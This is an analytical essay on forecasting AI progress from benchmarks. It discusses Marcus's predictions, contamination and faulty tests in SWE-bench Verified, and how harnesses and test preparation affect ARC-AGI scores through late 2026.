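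*The "Length" of "Horizons"* offers a reason why forecasters who look only at benchmarks might overestimate progress on other tasks. To put a problem on an automatically scored test, someone has to know exactly what counts as a solution, and developers can then train models on that criterion. The post compares forecasting from benchmarks alone to predicting the moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

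METR's November results are consistent with this, since models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, according to Newsroom America. Marcus and Davis had also mocked a 2025 prediction that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest tasks that take people over an hour. More than a year later, Hong found that no leading model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. That standard is higher than "a reasonable job", but the skeptics look closer to the truth about this prediction.

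In May 2026, Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would complete under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test made from online freelance work.

### Marcus on the advances of 2026

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, wrote that the OpenAI model seemed to be "a genuine advance", though he did not think it was AGI. While playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra kept compact notes on how each game worked, including the lengths of movable parts and what each control did. Marcus called this extraordinarily vindicating, because he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He said the key question was how robust the ability would prove.

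He made a similar argument in November, after the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". But Marcus stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on the proof checker Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to Deep Blue's chess victory, an astonishing feat that didn't lead to much else.

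The comparison with Deep Blue is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for programming and office work. Also, Lean mainly checks proofs, which a person or program still has to find. Marcus makes a stronger point when he says that automatic checking makes mathematics unusually well suited to AI.

Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, at the end of 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and turning proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. The Riemann proof came later, and the formal proof task now looks like one of those AI is most likely to complete.

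The record shows that Marcus always expected progress to come from adding symbols to neural networks, and that in 2024 he predicted that methods based on checking would help mathematics more than other fields. He uses both points to answer the accusation that he shifted his ground. In 2022 he warned that deep learning was hitting a wall, and when AI kept improving he claimed the improvement as a victory for his own approach.

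Marcus counts a wide range of things as symbolic, including code interpreters, proof checkers and the notes a model writes for itself. If any use of symbols confirms his view, almost no advance could count against it. Enthusiasts for scaling can reasonably say that they were hoping for a neural network that learns to write useful notes, and Marcus admits that little is known about how Astra works.

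Where the gains occur matters more to a forecaster than the label. METR tests models together with their tools, so its trend includes progress in either. Marcus's prediction about checkable fields is more useful than his claim of vindication because it can be tested. Rapid gains in work that no computer can score would count against it.

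## Whether rising scores show generalization: contamination, saturation and the ARC-AGI results

SWE-bench Verified used to be the standard benchmark for whether AI models could fix real software. Each task describes a problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check the model's repair. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, growing contamination and faulty tests. OpenAI compared training a model on the test problems and their solutions to showing students the questions and answers before an exam. It looked for faulty tests because the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those, or at least 16% of the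 whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem without having memorized any solutions might therefore score no more than about 84%. Near that ceiling, a higher score can be a sign of contamination, because a model can pass a faulty test by reproducing the original fix from memory.

Contamination makes progress look faster than it is, while faulty tests can make scores plateau even if models keep improving.

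In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam showed models a bug report but none of the code, and asked which file contained the bug. The highest accuracy was 76% for projects in SWE-bench and 53% for projects outside it. Memory of the test problems probably explains part of the difference. But the SWE-bench projects are also well known, so models may simply have learned how the projects' files are organized.

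### Why hidden tests are not enough

The usual remedy for contamination is to keep the test questions secret. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The ARC Prize Foundation tests companies' models on the "semi-private" set, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, where they could leak. It reserves the other, private set for final scoring in its annual competition, where entries run offline.

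Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorizing the answers, but developers can still train it on the public puzzles and on many new ones like them. The secret puzzles may then closely resemble ones the model has trained on. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a sign of this in *ARC Prize 2025*. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC uses those colors for 3 and 6, but the model had received only grids of numbers, and its instructions mentioned neither ARC nor colors.

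Chollet and colleagues concluded that the model's training data contained a good deal of ARC material. They couldn't tell whether Google had put it there deliberately, or how much it had raised the score. They also thought that only a model with some ability to adapt could benefit from this material, since the hidden puzzles still differ from the public ones. A high score on a hidden test can therefore reflect both preparation and generalization, in unknown proportions.

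### The ARC-AGI record

The table combines scores from the Foundation's reports, ARC Prize's *Results* page, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on December 4. The Foundation now uses two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. The standard one lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. A dash marks a detail missing from the published figure.

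| Version | Date | System | Score | Test set | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | — | — |
| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | — | — |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | Semi-private | — |
| 1 | December 2024 | o3 with 172 times the computing power | 87.5% | Semi-private | — |
| 2 | November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | Private | Team's own, offline |
| 2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | — |
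| 2 | December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | 91.25% | Private | Team's own, offline |
| 3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | 0.51% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Semi-private | — |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Semi-private | Provider adapter |
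| 3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | Semi-private | Provider adapter |
| 3 | December 2026 | Tufa Labs, competition winner | 72.56% | Hidden | Team's own, offline |

In a statement that Willison (2024) reposted, Chollet wrote that o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models", and that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating. With the extra computing power, o3 also passed the 80% mark that he and Patel had discussed six months earlier. But it had trained on ARC's public training puzzles. It's debatable whether this violated his condition about training material, since the Foundation publishes those puzzles so that systems can learn the format and the basic concepts.

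ARC-AGI-1 is now saturated. Ten of the entries on the *Results* page since June 2026 have the same score on it, 98.5%. Two of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6, both dated September 2, scored 35% and 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3, a difference that their ARC-AGI-1 scores don't show.

### How much depends on the harness

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on the simple games in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the Foundation's harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

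OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarized what would otherwise have been deleted. The score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average human tester had scored 48% on those games. So GPT-5.6 Sol was much closer to an ordinary player than its official score suggested.

Chollet accepted most of this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considered general settings fair if they are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He still ruled out harnesses that were made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. The headline's comparison is unreliable, though, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% came from the hidden ones, which are harder.

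The choice of harness still changes the rankings. GPT-6.2 Astra has the top score with the provider adapter but trails Claude Fable 5.2 by 11 points with the standard harness. Faisal reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it. A forecaster who compared the July score with the standard harness to the September score with the adapter would greatly exaggerate the pace of progress. But the harness can't explain the whole rise, because OpenAI's best score with the standard harness still went from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months.

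Harnesses built for these games can have larger effects. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95%. This score is somewhat inflated because Zeng and colleagues reran any game on which the model scored below 80 with a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Developers can also study the public games, and with one such harness a model scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

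The competition is a better test of such methods because its games are hidden. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard using an openly available language model and a single graphics card. Its agents try short series of moves and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code, without training on the test games. So a good harness can work on games its makers haven't seen. Frieder credits many design choices rather than a single breakthrough, so people supplied much of the method for learning a new game. On Chollet's view, some of the credit for the score then belongs to the developers.

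### Do the scores show generalization?

Each version of ARC-AGI went unsolved until developers concentrated on it. If 85% counts as solving the test, version 1 took five years to solve, version 2 took about 15 months at most, and version 3 took a little over five months. The shorter times could mean that models are getting better at learning new things, or that companies now prepare for each new test sooner and with more resources.

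Comparing scores across versions helps to separate these explanations. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and were almost level on ARC-AGI-2, with 81.7% and 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scored 2.55% and Sonnet scored 72.44%. The *Results* page doesn't label the harness, which may account for part of the gap. Even so, a model can evidently become very good at the puzzles without learning to explore an unfamiliar game, so the puzzle scores measured something narrower than the ability to adapt.

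Results from very small systems also suggest that a higher ARC-AGI score doesn't necessarily mean broader ability. Chollet and colleagues describe the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, nine times GPT-4o's score, although GPT-4o can do far more kinds of work. Chollet made a similar argument about Deep Blue, whose skill at chess did not show general intelligence.

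A right answer can also come from the wrong rule. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain their solutions to ARC-style puzzles that each test a simple concept. When the puzzles were given as text, some models were as accurate as people, but their rules relied on superficial patterns much more often than people's did. When the puzzles were given as images, the models were far less accurate, yet they often stated the intended rule and failed to apply it. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate a model's grasp of the concepts on text puzzles and understate it on image puzzles.

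Results on the games are harder to explain away, because a superficial rule can produce one correct grid but is less likely to get a player through a series of levels that keep adding complications. The scored games were also hidden.

Astra also played the games efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of moves Astra made on each level with the median for people who completed that level. With the provider adapter, Astra used fewer moves on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI, because it thought a model that solved a game would still need to explore much more than a person. ARC Prize acknowledges that this clear prediction, derived from Chollet's idea of intelligence, was wrong, and reports that once a leading model understands how a game works, the model generally plays about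 as efficiently as people do.

Efficiency can be measured in money as well as moves. Astra's 99.9% score shows that it needed little experience of each game, but the run cost $18,817. Even if it had covered all 110 hidden games, that would be $171 a game, at least 13 times the roughly $12.78 per game that the Foundation paid its human testers before bonuses. Prices tend to fall, so this gap is a weak reason to expect people to keep an advantage.

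The September results are therefore good evidence of generalization to new games of this type, but much weaker evidence about learning in general, because the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence that models learned from experience when they repeatedly played Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game. The report came out two months before Astra, so the newest models may do better.

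### What the jumps mean for forecasts

On ARC-AGI-1, scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. A straight line through those points reaches 85% in 2088, but o3 passed that mark before the end of 2024. Anyone who took the plateau as proof that language models would never solve the puzzles was also extrapolating from a benchmark, and their error was much larger than any in METR's forecasts. Chollet's narrower claim, that scaling alone would not be enough, held up better. Scaling had added only five points in four years, and the jump came with a model that reasons at length before it answers.

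Something similar happened with ARC-AGI-3 in a few months. The best official score rose from 0.51% in late March to 7.8% in early July. A straight line through those two scores reaches 100% in early 2030, while a constant doubling time reaches it in mid-October 2026. The doubling forecast was far better but still too slow, since it implied about 32% at the start of September, when Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. With only two data points, a forecaster cannot know which curve to choose.

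Scores can jump suddenly even when ability improves steadily. A model gets no credit for a partly correct answer to an ARC puzzle. Suppose a puzzle takes 20 steps and a model must get every one right. If it makes a mistake on 28% of steps, it solves almost no puzzles (0.72²⁰, or 0.1%). Halving the error rate to 14% raises its score to only 5%, but halving it twice more, to 3.5%, raises the score to 49%.

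This is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on a single test's percentage score. A low, flat score is weak evidence that an ability is far off, and a steep rise is weak evidence that progress has sped up. METR's time horizon partly avoids the problem if some of the tasks are near the limit of what a model can do.

### The invention gap

After Astra's result, ARC Prize spoke of a "step-function change" in what leading models can do and of meaningful progress towards generalization. It did not call Astra AGI, and it had said when it launched the games that saturating them would not prove AGI. That position is consistent with the criterion Chollet gave in December 2024, that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. No single benchmark could show that this criterion had been met, so ARC Prize has an answer to critics who might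 accuse it of changing its standard after the fact.

The Foundation now thinks the main difference is what it calls the invention gap. According to Faisal, it believes AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. Its examples are OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. It says both drew on abilities that the games test, such as planning, memory and exploration. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, which it aims to release in the first quarter of 2027, will test the ability to create new ideas, not just apply known ones.

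The two will be hard to tell apart. A mathematician who proved the Riemann hypothesis without a computer would get credit for inventing something, even if the proof came from an exhaustive search. The new aim also fits poorly with Chollet's criterion, because most people rarely have ideas that are new to the world. If ARC-AGI-4 requires such ideas, a low score won't show that AI lacks something ordinary people have. To keep to the criterion, the Foundation will have to find small inventions that almost anyone can make.
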